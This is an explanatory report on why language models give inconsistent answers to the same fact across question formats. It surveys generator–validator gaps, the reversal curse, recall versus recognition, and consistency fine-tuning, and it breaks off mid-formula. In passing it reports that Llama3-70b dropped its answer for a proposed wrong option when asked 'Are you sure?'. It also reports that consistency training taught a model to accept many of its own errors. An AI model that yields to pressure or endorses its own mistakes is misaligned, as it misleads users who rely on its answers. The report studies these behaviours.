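# Why language models answer the same question differently in different formats

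## How one model can give two answers to the same question

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Gemini are built on such models. A model sometimes answers the same question differently when a user asks it in a different format. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of LMs* (Li, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2023) reported that in September 2023 ChatGPT answered "15" to "what is 7+8" but "False" to "7+8=15, True or False". Models from 2025 and 2026 still give inconsistent answers of this kind to factual questions.

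*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses the example that the band Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk, a club in Manchester. A user could test a model on this fact in at least five formats.

| Question format | What the user types | Answer that fits the fact |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Free text | Where did Oasis play their first gig? | The Boardwalk |
| Multiple choice | Where did Oasis play their first gig? A. The Haçienda, B. The Boardwalk, C. The Cavern Club, D. The Marquee | B |
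| Yes/no, right candidate | Did Oasis play their first gig at the Boardwalk? | Yes |
| Yes/no, wrong candidate | Did Oasis play their first gig at the Haçienda? | No |
| Free text, reversed | Which famous band played their first gig at the Boardwalk? | Oasis |

A model contradicts itself if it writes "the Boardwalk" in free text but answers "no" when the user proposes the Boardwalk. It also contradicts itself if it writes "the Boardwalk" but picks option A, or if it answers "yes" to both yes/no questions, since a first gig has only one venue. A model that writes "the Haçienda" and then rejects the Boardwalk is consistent but wrong both times, so agreement between formats doesn't guarantee that the answers are correct.

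A model that names a different band in answer to the reversed question has made a mistake, but it has not strictly contradicted its earlier answer, because two bands can start out in the same club. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) states the general condition that a fact "A stands in relation R to B" has a fair reversal only if an inverse relation leads from B back to A. Swapping the two names does not always produce such a relation. To deal with this, Calderon and colleagues discarded any fact if a web search showed that its questions had more than one answer. When the reversal is fair and a model trained on "A is B" still cannot produce A when asked about B, researchers call the failure the reversal curse.

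A model acts as a generator when it has to produce an answer, and as a validator (many authors prefer "verifier") when it has to judge whether a given answer is correct. A generator–validator gap is any systematic difference between what a model produces and what it accepts. Either the generator or the validator can be wrong. In the 7+8 example, the generator was right and the validator was wrong.

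### From probabilities to an answer

All five questions end in the same operation. The model takes in the text so far, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes for every token in its vocabulary the probability that it comes next. The software picks one token, appends it, and the model computes again. This is next-token prediction. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer:

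P(answer | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

For any question, a language model gives each possible answer a probability, and the reply is usually one random draw from that distribution. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times in the same format, with the instruction to reply only if it knew. The answers were 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn. Researchers comparing formats have to separate this random variation from a real effect of format, which is why Calderon and colleagues drew eight responses to every question and counted a question as passed only when more than half of the gradable responses were correct. Researchers can also remove most of the randomness by always taking the most probable token.

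Even without any scatter, the same probability distribution can give two different results. Suppose a model gives the right answer, "the Boardwalk", a probability of 30%, gives "the Haçienda" 10%, and spreads the other 60% thinly over dozens of other venues. It will answer correctly in about three out of ten free-text responses, but a researcher who compares the probabilities of the Boardwalk and the Haçienda will find the Boardwalk ahead every time. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) point out that production and forced choice rely on the same distribution, but a forced choice can give the right answer even when that distribution is less precise.

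It also matters whether the model learned a fact in training or reads it in the prompt. Facts learned in training are "in weights", the numbers that determine the model's predictions, while facts in the current prompt are "in context". To study the difference, researchers often fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further on a small set of new text. In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) used statements about fictional celebrities, such as that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". They either fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on the statements or put the whole set in the prompt, then tested whether the model ranked the right name first out of four when given the description. With the statements in context, it was nearly perfect. After plain fine-tuning, it scored close to zero,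 well below the 25% expected from guessing, because it kept favoring names that had appeared in that position during training. *The Reversal Curse*, the 2023 paper that named the phenomenon, had already found this contrast, with GPT-3 models of four sizes reversing facts in the prompt with 97 to 100% accuracy.

So these models can carry out the inversion. They fail to carry it out on what they hold in weights.

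### What each format requires

The five questions about Oasis differ in how much of the answer they include. In free text, the model has to use "Oasis" and "first gig" to produce a name that isn't in the prompt. A yes/no question supplies the name, so the model only has to judge whether it fits. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, add that the output is also smaller. For a verdict, the model chooses between a couple of tokens, such as "True" and "False", while in free text it has to generate a sequence from the full vocabulary and could go wrong at each step.

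A model can also get a yes-or-no decision right without evaluating the candidate. A model that says "yes" to everything accepts every correct candidate, and Li and colleagues noted that it would also look perfectly consistent with its own earlier answers. The wrong-candidate question is meant to detect this. Davidson and colleagues report balanced accuracy, the average of the rate at which a model accepts correct answers and the rate at which it rejects incorrect ones. An always-yes model scores 50% on this measure, the same as random guessing.

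Guessing distorts comparisons between formats more generally. A model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses the rest will score 40% in free text, where blind guesses almost never succeed, 55% on four-option multiple choice and 70% on balanced yes/no questions, even though its knowledge is the same in all three. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), which compares a model's recall of academic papers' authors with its recognition of them, therefore corrects for the one-in-four chance of guessing correctly before measuring the gap.

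The term "multiple choice" covers two procedures. Lampinen and colleagues computed the probability of each option as a continuation and took the highest, without showing the model the options. In the more familiar procedure, the prompt lists the options under letters and the model replies with a letter. Showing the options changes the context, and therefore the distribution. The model also has to match its answer to a letter, which researchers call symbol binding. *Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) gives the example "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four lettered colours. The model has to arrive at "yellow" and then map "yellow" to "A".

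In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) located the two steps inside two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, answering easy school science questions. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a property off a model's internal activity, to identify the winning option. Right after the last option, probes in the middle layers could already identify the winning option's position in the list. The letter became readable only in late layers, close to the point of reply. When the researchers shuffled the letters but left the option texts in order, the probes at the end of the list could still identify the winning text but not its letter. So a model could select the Boardwalk and still output "A". The experiment did not test how often large models do this on hard questions.

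### Why producing and checking can come apart

Researchers use "generation–verification gap" for several phenomena with different causes. Davidson and colleagues sort them into factual, computational and aesthetic gaps.

The factual gap is the distance between recalling something and recognising it: producing the name of the club, as against agreeing that it was the Boardwalk. There is a statistical reason to expect producing to be harder. Kalai and colleagues argue that generating valid text implicitly involves deciding, for every candidate, whether it is valid. They turn this into an inequality:

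err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err is the share of a model's outputs that are errors, and err_iiv ("is it valid") is the error rate of a classifier on statements that are half valid and half erroneous. |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of plausible errors, and δ measures miscalibration, which the paper argues is small after the initial training. For birthdays, each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is only 1/364. If the dates were missing from the training data and the classifier can do no better than chance, err_iiv is about one half and the bound on err approaches one.

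The classifier in this proof counts a statement as valid whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. But when a user asks "is this correct?", the model's written answer comes from another computation, which the inequality does not constrain.

The computational gap concerns problems whose solutions are easier to check than to find. An example is finding a round trip on a road map that passes through every town exactly once, called a Hamiltonian cycle. Checking a proposed trip is quick, but nobody knows a method of finding one that stays fast as maps grow. Davidson and colleagues write that generation is "provably harder" for many such problems, which is too strong as a general statement because whether P equals NP remains an open question. Even so, a model can learn to check solutions without learning to find them. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025)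 shows this for a model that scores an answer by how much training has changed the answer's probability. Its scores can be accurate even if training raises the probability of a correct answer by no more than a constant factor. For example, if a correct round trip starts with a probability of one in a billion, tripling that can be enough to mark the trip as correct, but the model will still almost never generate it. The results of an experiment with Hamiltonian cycles and a model based on Pythia-1B agreed with the theory.

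Aesthetic gaps arise in matters of taste. Many people can tell that Shakespeare's prose is brilliant but cannot write like him. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues cite evidence that models prefer the output of stronger models to their own. Li and colleagues tested a related case by having a model rewrite a sentence to be funnier and then pick the funnier version. When the model picks the original, either its rewrite wasn't funnier or it misjudged the two versions, and there is no answer key to check which happened.

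This report focuses mainly on factual questions, because a fact has a right answer and an experimenter can control which training sentences state it. Sums and puzzles also have right answers, but a model's skill at them comes from training text too scattered to trace. If a model gives two answers to 7+8, it may also have miscalculated one of them, and we would learn little from that about how it stores information.

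### Entry, route and readout

Psychologists long ago found a version of the factual problem in people, who have more in memory than they can retrieve at any moment. In *Availability Versus Accessibility of Information in Memory for Words*, Tulving and Pearlstone (1966) had subjects learn lists of up to 48 words grouped into categories. Subjects who saw the category names at the test recalled more words than those who did not, so many of the words that the second group failed to recall must still have been in memory. Koriat (2000) gives the everyday example of someone who cannot recall an acquaintance's name but may still recognise it among others.

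People sometimes recall words that they fail to recognise, so recognition is not always the easier test. In *Recognition failure of recallable words in semantic memory* (1978), 54 subjects failed to recognise 53.4% of the famous surnames that they later recalled when given a cue. Tulving found a smaller effect in *When is recall higher than recognition?*, where subjects who had learned 48 word pairs perfectly failed to recognise about a tenth of the words. He argued that recall is higher than recognition whenever its cues give better access to what is stored. On that account, the cue matters more than whether the subject produces an answer or chooses one.

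For language models, the same distinction needs three parts. A stored entry is whatever in the weights lets the model answer one kind of query about a fact. The route is how a particular wording leads to that entry. The readout is the computation that turns the stored information into a particular form of answer, such as a name, a letter or a "yes". If the model has no entry for the Boardwalk, it will fail in every format, apart from lucky guesses. If the entry exists but "Boardwalk" is a poor cue for it, the model may fail the reversed question in free text but answer it correctly when "Oasis" is among the options. If the model identifies the right option but outputs the wrong letter, the fault is in the readout.

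Researchers can change how they get an answer from a model while keeping nearly everything else the same. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) compares the probabilities a model assigns to words with what the model writes when asked which word is more likely. The paper treats the probabilities as the true measure of the model's predictions, so it attributes any shortfall in the written answers to the prompting.

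*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) reports that fine-tuning lowered a model's free-text score on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, from 63.1 to 43.8, but barely changed its multiple-choice accuracy. The first token of the correct answer also stayed near the top of the model's ranking. The free-text score requires an exact match, so some of the drop may come from changes in wording. But a model that had lost the facts should have done worse at multiple choice too, so fine-tuning probably damaged how the model retrieves the facts or how it turns them into an answer.

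Calderon and colleagues call the two possibilities "empty shelves" and "lost keys". They count a fact as encoded if a model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it, and as known only if the model also answers four free-text questions about it, two direct and two reversed. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encode 95 to 98% of 2,150 facts, yet without intermediate reasoning they fail to recall roughly a quarter to a third. However, the test for encoding runs in only one direction. If a model completes the passage about Oasis, its weights hold something that leads from Oasis to the Boardwalk, but a question that starts from the Boardwalk may not draw on it.

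Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, ask whether training that removes the reversal curse gives a model one fact that works in both directions or adds a second, separately indexed entry for the reversed query. The same question applies to every format in the table. A model that recognises "Oasis" in a list but cannot produce the name may have one entry for recognising it and lack another for producing it. Or it may have a single entry that a shallow search finds only when the prompt already contains most of the answer.

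## Four explanations and what each predicts

There are four main explanations for why a model's answers disagree. The separate-entries view is that a model stores what we call one fact several times and uses each entry for one kind of query. The unequal-access view is that the model stores the fact once but retrieves it more easily for some questions than for others. The test-artefact view is that much of the disagreement comes from how researchers request and score answers. The no-single-belief view is that the model has no one belief for its answers to match or contradict. Few researchers hold any of these views in a pure form, and some papers provide arguments for two of them.

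### Separate entries

Training adjusts a model's weights to make each next token of a text more probable. Coda-Forno and colleagues write a fact as a source s, a relation r and a target t. In "Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk", the source is Oasis and the target is the Boardwalk. The sentence therefore trains the probability of the target given the other two:

p(t | s, r)

The reversed question needs a different probability:

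p(s | r, t)

The sentence doesn't train the model to predict "Oasis" from the venue, because "Oasis" comes before the venue. Coda-Forno and colleagues argue that a model learns to answer the reversed question only if some part of its training requires it to predict the source. In their experiments, reversal accuracy fell to zero without such training.

Training could still produce a shared entry as a by-product. The model might form a single representation of the fact that has no direction, or it might learn a general operation that turns any forward fact into its reverse. Coda-Forno and colleagues looked for both and found little sign of either, though their method could only detect linear relations between internal states. They conclude that their results are "consistent with" two distinct entries, a weaker claim than having found two.

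The view also fits a common account of where models store facts. Each layer of a language model contains a block called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Coda-Forno and colleagues draw on a 2021 proposal that these blocks can work as key–value memories. A key is a pattern that the block responds to, and its value is what the block then contributes to the prediction. A key that matches "Oasis" together with "first gig" might have a value that makes "Boardwalk" more probable. A question that mentions the Boardwalk but not Oasis does not activate that key, so the key does not help answer it.

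*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to much more than reversals. The title comes from experiments on rats that Blodgett began in 1929 and Tolman later elaborated. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty explored a maze and ignored the food and water in it, but when the experimenters put them back hungry, they hurried to where the food was. They had learned something that was of no use to them at the time. Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models mostly fail to do this. Let x be a text, t a question about it and f(x, t) the answer. A model that trains on x, t and f(x, t) generally won't learn to answer a different question t′ without x in its context, even if it could have predicted that t′ was a likely question and could have answered it with x in context. Since t′ never appears in training, there is "no direct pressure" on the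 weights to store its answer in a usable way.

Coda-Forno and colleagues make their claim only about direction. One could extend it to question formats by arguing that "Boardwalk" after "their first gig at the" and "Yes" after a question are different predictions, so training on one need not improve the other. But models correctly answer many questions whose wordings appear in no training text, so a great many wordings must share an entry. Anyone who argues that formats have separate entries would have to specify which kinds of query share one and which do not.

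### Unequal access

The case for unequal access starts from the information that training leaves in the model. If a model has learned p(t | s, r) for every band, then Bayes' rule, the standard formula for turning a conditional probability around, gives the reverse:

p(s | r, t) = p(t | s, r) · p(s | r) / Σ p(t | s′, r) · p(s′ | r)

The sum runs over every band s′ that the model has learned about. So a model that has only learned the forward direction contains, in a sense, the answer to the reversed question. But to extract it this way, the model would have to check the Boardwalk against every band it knows, which is a lot of computation for one token. If the prompt lists four bands, the model only has to check those four.

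Lampinen and colleagues had a model draw inferences from the training text in context, then added those inferences to the text. They found that fine-tuning on the expanded text generalised much better. The original text already implied the reversals, so the additions contained no new information about the facts, but they made those implications explicit and so easier for the model to use at test time. The paper connects this to "learning by thinking", the psychologist Tania Lombrozo's term for gaining usable knowledge by computation alone.

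For recognition and recall, Davidson and colleagues add an argument from statistical learning theory, where learning a boundary between two classes is generally easier than learning the full joint distribution of inputs and outputs. A weak association between Oasis and the Boardwalk may be enough for a model to pick the Boardwalk over the Haçienda, but not over every other venue. Davidson and colleagues suggest that a fact has to appear more often in training before a model can produce it than before the model can recognise it. If there is a single entry, then as it grows stronger the model would go from failing at both tasks, to recognising the Boardwalk without being able to name it, to doing both.

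Models can also hold information that they fail to use. In one of the *Latent learning* experiments, models learned "codebooks" that pair each symbol with a code. They could write out a codebook from memory, and could encode a message when the codebook was in the prompt. Without it in the prompt, they almost always failed on pairs that they had seen listed in training but had never used for encoding. Lampinen and colleagues write that models "often contain the information they need to solve a task" but cannot put the pieces together. That sounds like a single store with poor access, but the experiment does not rule out separate entries. The model may have an entry for reciting the pair but none for encoding with it.

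None of these papers claims that a model has a single store. Davidson and colleagues come close to denying it, since they recommend treating verification and generation as "distinct capabilities" with different learning dynamics. The psychological theories they cite in support propose partly distinct mechanisms for recall and recognition, but their paper leaves the question of mechanism to future work. Lampinen and colleagues compare what models can do with facts in weights and in context, and don't address how many entries a fact has. The "lost keys" of Calderon and colleagues are closer to the unequal-access view, but their test for encoding runs in one direction. The two sides aren't rival camps, since Arslan Chaudhry co-wrote both Lampinen papers and the paper that argues for distinct entries.

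### Faults in the test

A model can also give a wrong answer because of how a researcher asked the question. Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy give an example from grammar in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. If a researcher asks a model which word is most likely to follow "The keys to the cabinet" and it prefers "is" to "are", the model may lack the grammatical rule, or it may have the rule but be unable to report what follows from it. So a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that the model lacks the knowledge.

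Hu and Levy compare this to the distinction in linguistics between competence, what a speaker knows, and performance, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a given occasion. They suggest that a language model's competence lies in the probabilities it assigns to sentences, and its performance in its replies to prompts. They tested GPT-3-era models on word prediction, plausibility and grammar, so applying the distinction to facts like the Oasis gig extends their argument. The extension is fair because a model's "no" to the Boardwalk could likewise reflect a failure of either competence or performance.

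Some faults are outside the model. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) argues that much of the variation researchers see when they reword a prompt comes from rigid scoring. A scoring program that looks for an exact match with "the Boardwalk" will reject "a Manchester club called Boardwalk". The study compares different wordings of the same task, so it does not measure the gap between producing an answer and checking one. Some variation also remained after better scoring.

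The size of a generator–validator gap also depends on which candidates the researcher proposes. Davidson and colleagues define a score for checking in which α is the share of proposed answers that are wrong:

U_V = (1 − α) · P(accept a correct answer) + α · P(reject a wrong answer)

A model that always gives whichever verdict is more often right scores the larger of α and 1 − α without knowing anything, and they subtract that amount:

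U′_V = U_V − max(α, 1 − α)

If only one proposed answer in ten is wrong, a model that says "yes" every time scores 0.9 before the correction and zero after it. But the correction does not account for how hard the wrong answers are to reject. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". A researcher can therefore widen or narrow the gap by choosing less or more plausible wrong answers, without changing the model.

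"Artefact" describes some of these faults better than others. Marking a correct answer wrong is a scoring error and has nothing to do with the model. A tendency to say "yes", or to match the right answer to the wrong letter, is part of the model's behaviour and will mislead someone who relies on its yes/no or multiple-choice answers. These tendencies are artefacts only for a researcher who wants to find out what the model has stored.

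### No single belief

Under all three explanations so far, one can still ask what the model really thinks. In January 2026, Josh Batson, a research scientist at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, argued that this question assumes too much. He compared it to asking what a book really thinks when two of its pages contradict each other.

In pre-training, the first phase of training, a language model learns to predict how documents continue. Anthropic lists books, news articles, code and forum conversations among these documents. The people who wrote them disagree with each other, and some are wrong or writing fiction. To predict a forum post by someone who thinks Oasis started at the Haçienda, the model has to continue the post as if that were true. Pre-training rewards it for doing so and does not penalise it for giving a different venue in the next document. The model might well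 be consistent about many facts, because most documents that mention them agree, but pre-training does not require this.

Batson also had evidence from inside a model. The Decoder's *AI models don't have a unified "self"*, which summarises an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Anthropic found separate mechanisms in Claude for knowing that bananas are yellow and for confirming that "Bananas are yellow" is true. According to this account, the two mechanisms are not connected, so contradictory answers come from different, uncoordinated parts of the model. The Decoder also suggests that expecting humanlike mental coherence from a language model may be a category error. This is a second-hand report of one example, and it doesn't establish how common such separation is.

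The premise that training never imposed coherence is fair for pre-training but less secure for the finished models that people use. Companies train their models further after pre-training, and much of that training rewards correct answers to questions. If it rewards "the Boardwalk" in free text and "yes" to the Boardwalk in a yes/no question, it pushes the two answers into agreement, even if nobody set out to train for consistency.

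### Five tests

The four explanations predict different results in at least some of the following tests. "Gap" here means the difference in accuracy between two formats.

| Test | Separate entries | Unequal access | Test artefact | No single belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Matched scoring: grade every format by meaning and correct for guessing and acceptance bias | Gap remains | Gap remains | Gap mostly disappears | No prediction |
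| Train in one format, test in another | Failure, unless training also covers the second kind of query | Success at recognition first, and at recall after more training | Success in both, once the scoring is fair | No prediction |
| Change a fact through one format | Only queries that use the retrained entry change | The new answer spreads to other formats; the old one may linger in easier ones | All formats change together, once the scoring is fair | No prediction |
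| Overlap of internal mechanisms | Little overlap where the model looks up the fact | Same entry, different routes to it | Same entry, different readouts; no prediction about marking errors | Separation expected but not required |
| Supply the fact in context | Gap closes | Gap closes | Gap remains if the answer format or acceptance bias caused it | No prediction |

Matched scoring is the most direct test of the artefact view, but it is easy to match too much. Suppose a researcher scores recall by comparing the probabilities of four venues, because the multiple-choice question has four options. That makes the scoring equal, but it also removes the competition from all other venues, which makes recall hard according to the unequal-access view. A gap that disappears under this procedure could therefore support either view. Grading free-text answers by their meaning avoids this problem. It is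 also the only option for models whose developers do not release probabilities. Hu and Levy faced this difficulty in 2023, when OpenAI restricted access to probabilities for one of its models.

To train a model in one format and test it in another, researchers need invented facts. The web contains sentences that run from Oasis to the Boardwalk and probably others that run the opposite way, so a model that answers both questions may have trained on both. With an invented fact, the researcher knows which direction and format the model has seen. Success in an untrained format would then be evidence against the idea that the model stores a separate entry for each format, unless it could infer the answer some other way. When Lampinen and colleagues embedded facts in a larger body of knowledge, fine-tuned models did better than chance on reversals, possibly because they could infer the answers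 from related statements. For example, a model that never learned "eagles are a type of bird" might infer it from "eagles have wings".

The unequal-access view is harder to refute than its row in the table suggests. Its simple form predicts that recognition is always at least as easy as recall, so a model that could produce answers it then rejected would be a counterexample, once the researcher had ruled out a bias towards "no". But on Tulving's account of cues, a model could recall what it fails to recognise. That version is consistent with such a result, but it predicts very little unless someone can specify in advance which cues are good.

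A researcher might fine-tune a model on statements that Oasis first played at the Haçienda, then ask it yes/no questions about the venue. If the model has a separate entry for checking claims, and the training does not change it, the model will still accept the old answer, the Boardwalk, and reject the Haçienda. If there is only one entry, the model should now accept the Haçienda. It might also accept the Boardwalk, because a weakened association can still be enough for a "yes". Davidson and colleagues found models that accepted both the old and the new answer, and call this a "multi-verse" state. This could happen with one entry that contains both answers, or with two entries if the training reached both but left the old answer in one. A model that answers "yes" to everything would also accept both venues, so the researcher needs to ask about a third, such as the Cavern Club, which a model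 that has stored only the first two should reject.

The separate-entries and unequal-access views make different predictions about the middle of the process, where the model retrieves the fact, so studies of internal mechanisms need to examine that stage. Any two English questions about Oasis will share some early processing of the words, and any two answers in different forms will differ near the output, so neither pattern is much evidence about storage. A researcher could alter the part of the model that supplies "Boardwalk" in free text and see whether the yes/no answer changes too. If it does, the two formats share that part, although a large alteration could also damage both answers for unrelated reasons.

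The unequal-access and separate-entries views both predict that putting the fact in the prompt will help, although this result is often taken to favour unequal access. Lampinen and colleagues consider four cases based on the fact that Plato taught Aristotle. They expect a trained model to answer "Who did Plato teach?" with or without the fact in the prompt, but "Who taught Aristotle?" only with it. Success on the reversed question with the fact in the prompt shows that the model can do the inversion, and success on the forward question without it shows that training stored something. Failure on the reversed question without the fact in the prompt could then come from a missing entry or from an entry that the question did not reach. Adding the fact to the prompt cannot settle how the weights store it, because the model can then answer without retrieving the fact from its weights.

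The test is more useful against the artefact view. If a model has just read that Oasis first played at the Boardwalk and still says "yes" when asked if it was the Haçienda, or still picks the wrong letter, it has trouble with the form of the answer (or with reading the passage). If context closes the whole gap, a researcher can mostly rule out such faults.

### Which views can be true together

For a particular fact and pair of questions, the separate-entries and unequal-access views conflict over whether the model uses the same stored information for both questions. But both views can be correct for different pairs. A model might have separate entries for the two directions of the Oasis fact, but use one entry for both free text and multiple choice in the forward direction, with unequal success. Sharing can also be partial. If an entry consists of many weights, two questions might use some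 of the same ones, and there would be no exact answer to whether the model has one entry or two.

A model could use different readouts for different formats whether it stores the fact in one entry or in separate entries. One entry could feed both the computation that writes "B" and the one that writes "the Boardwalk". Separate mechanisms for "yes" and for "Boardwalk" are therefore evidence for separate entries only if researchers show that the separation extends back to where the model retrieves the fact.

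The artefact view conflicts with the other views only if someone claims that it explains all of the disagreement. Suppose recognition beats recall by 20 percentage points, and better scoring removes 12 of them. The artefact view explains those 12 points, and something else has to explain the other eight.

The artefact view and the no-single-belief view also conflict in a less obvious way. A test can misrepresent what a model knows only if the model knows something definite apart from the test. For word prediction this is hard to dispute, because a model's probability for the next word is whatever the model computes. But a model has several probabilities that bear on where Oasis first played. It assigns one to "the Boardwalk" after an unfinished statement, another to the same words after a question, and a third to "Yes" when someone proposes the Boardwalk. If these disagree, a defender of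 the artefact view needs a reason to treat one as the model's knowledge and the others as faulty reports of it. Someone who shares Batson's view would say there is no such reason.

The no-single-belief view fits with separate entries, and the banana example would support both, but neither implies the other. Coda-Forno and colleagues propose that future training methods could couple the two directions of a fact, for example by penalising inconsistency between them. A model trained this way might keep two entries that always agreed, and it would be odd to deny that it had a single belief only because it stored the fact twice. Conversely, a model could use one entry to answer every question about where Oasis first played, but that entry could hold the Boardwalk and the Haçienda at nearly equal strength. The model's answer would then depend on small differences in wording, even though it had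 only one entry.

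## How often models reject their own answers

The simplest test for disagreement between formats is to ask a model a question, then show it its own answer and ask whether that answer is correct. The test needs no answer key. Li and colleagues turned it into a measure in 2023 and called it generator–validator consistency. In the naive version they start from, a pair of responses is consistent if the model, as validator, outputs "True" for the answer it gave as generator. The model's score is the percentage of consistent pairs.

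### The trouble with simple agreement

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right. As a validator, it accepts 90% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones. That is 63 right answers and 12 wrong ones, so its consistency is 75%. Here is how two other validators would score on the same 100 answers.

| Validator | Accepts right answers | Accepts wrong answers | Simple consistency | Balanced accuracy |
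| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Says "True" to everything | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| The one in the example | 90% | 40% | 75% | 75% |
| Never makes a mistake | 100% | 0% | 70% | 100% |

Simple consistency ranks the three in the reverse of the correct order. A model that is right 70% of the time should reject 30% of its own answers, so a high rate of agreement can mean it is accepting wrong ones.

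Chern, Hu and colleagues (2024) asked nine models 500 common-sense questions and then asked each model whether its own response was a reasonable answer, yes or no. The share of answers that the models endorsed ranged from 44.4% for Qwen1.5-14b to 94.4% for Llama3-70b. *BeHonest* suggests that Llama3-70b may "understand" its output better because of its size and training. But its results on another test in the same benchmark suggest that it may instead tend to agree with whatever the prompt proposes (an acceptance bias). When the researchers replied to a multiple-choice answer with "Are you sure?" and proposed a random wrong option, Llama3-70b kept its answer only 33.6% of the time, the lowest rate of the nine, while Qwen1.5-14b kept its answer 92.8% of the time. The two tests use different formats, so the comparison is imperfect.

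Li and colleagues prevent an always-yes model from scoring well by randomising the queries in one of two ways. In some tasks, they randomly ask the generator for either a correct or an incorrect answer. Let r be 1 if they asked for a correct answer and −1 if an incorrect one, and let v be 1 if the validator outputs "True" and −1 if it outputs "False". The pair is consistent only if r = v. An always-yes model scores 50%, because it fails whenever the generator was asked for an incorrect answer.

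This puts the three validators above in the right order. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer in 95% of the cases where the researcher asks for one. The always-yes validator scores 50%, the validator in the example about 66%, and the perfect validator 82.5%. The perfect validator scores below 100% because the generator makes mistakes, so a low score could be due to either the generator or the validator.

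In the other tasks, the validator chooses between two texts, which Li and colleagues label A and B in random order, so a model that always picks A also scores 50%.

They applied the measure to six tasks. The last two columns give the percentage of consistent pairs for GPT-4 and for Alpaca-30B, an open model.

| Task | What the generator does | What the validator does | GPT-4 | Alpaca-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
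| Arithmetic | Gives a right and a wrong answer to a sum | Says whether an answer is correct | 75.6 | 53.9 |
| Plan arithmetic | Changes one number in an equation to hit, or miss, a target | Says whether the new equation is correct | 62.0 | 50.2 |
| Trivia | Gives a right and a misleading answer | Picks the right one | 95.3 | 79.9 |
| Style transfer | Rewrites a sentence, for example to be funnier | Picks the funnier version | 94.3 | 74.6 |
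| Prompt prioritisation | Writes as a persona whose beliefs conflict with the task | Picks the persona more likely to have written the text | 52.0 | 49.0 |
| Harmful questions | Replies harmlessly, or harmfully | Says whether the reply is harmful | – | 51.6 |

On average, GPT-4 was consistent in 75.8% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 79.1% and Alpaca-30B in 59.9%. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5 mainly because its consistency was close to chance on prompt prioritisation. Li and colleagues ran these tests in June 2023, and the models are now several generations old.

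Even for its time, GPT-4's 95.3% on trivia doesn't show that it would have kept choosing its answers over the best alternatives, because the model writes the misleading answers itself. For example, it offers "John" as a decoy for Bruce Willis's real first name, Walter, and a model that writes poor decoys can reject them easily.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Li and colleagues also tried to train the inconsistency away. In consistency fine-tuning, they collect a model's generator and validator responses, discard every inconsistent pair, and fine-tune the model to make the remaining responses more probable. The improved model then supplies the pairs for another round. Nobody has to provide correct answers. After three rounds, Alpaca-30B's average consistency had risen from 65.1% to 94.1%, while fine-tuning on all pairs, consistent or not, left it at 63.4%. (The starting figure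 is higher than the 59.9% above mainly because the model now reasoned step by step in the two arithmetic tasks.)

On trivia, training improved the model's agreement with itself far more than its accuracy. Consistency rose from 79.9% to 96.4%, but the share of free-text answers that matched the answer key rose only from 66.3% to 67.5%, and the validator's accuracy from 65.4% to 69.6%. The trained model therefore accepted nearly all of its answers, even though about a third of them did not match the key. Some of those were probably right but worded differently. Still, training must have taught the model to accept many of its mistakes.

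Other tasks benefited more. In prompt prioritisation, the generator's score doubled from 41.8% to 83.7%. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to the two sides' relative strengths. If the generator and the validator are good at different things, the answers they agree on are better than either side's answers alone, and both can learn from them. If one side is much stronger, the agreed answers mostly reflect that side, and only the weaker one improves. Agreement on trivia wasn't a strong sign of truth to begin with, since the answers both sides agreed on scored only 10% higher than the rest.

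The gain in consistency carried over to a second set of factual questions that the training had not covered, where consistency rose from 71.4% to 86.1%. According to the no-single-belief view, pre-training never required a model's answers to fit together, but a fairly small amount of further training can evidently make them fit, at least on the surface. The experiment doesn't show what changed inside the model. The model may have started to use the same stored entry for both queries, or it may have learned to recognise the answer it would have given itself.

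### Agreement over all candidates

A consistency score only covers answers that the model gives. People also use language models to judge text that other models or people wrote, so the validator has to score candidates that the generator would rarely produce. *RankAlign* (Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes a stricter standard, which requires the validator's confidence to rise with the generator's across all candidates.

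One example is Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Its most probable next token after "Olives are a kind of" is "fruit", but when asked "Do you think olives are fruit?" it answers "No". It also makes the opposite error, saying yes when asked whether poodles are mammals even though "mammal" is a fairly improbable continuation of "A poodle is a kind of".

To measure this, Rodriguez and colleagues convert both probabilities to log-odds, a scale on which 0 means even odds. For the generator they use the first token A of the candidate answer:

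l_G = log [ P(A | generator prompt) / (1 − P(A | generator prompt)) ]

l_V = log [ P(Yes | validator prompt) / P(No | validator prompt) ]

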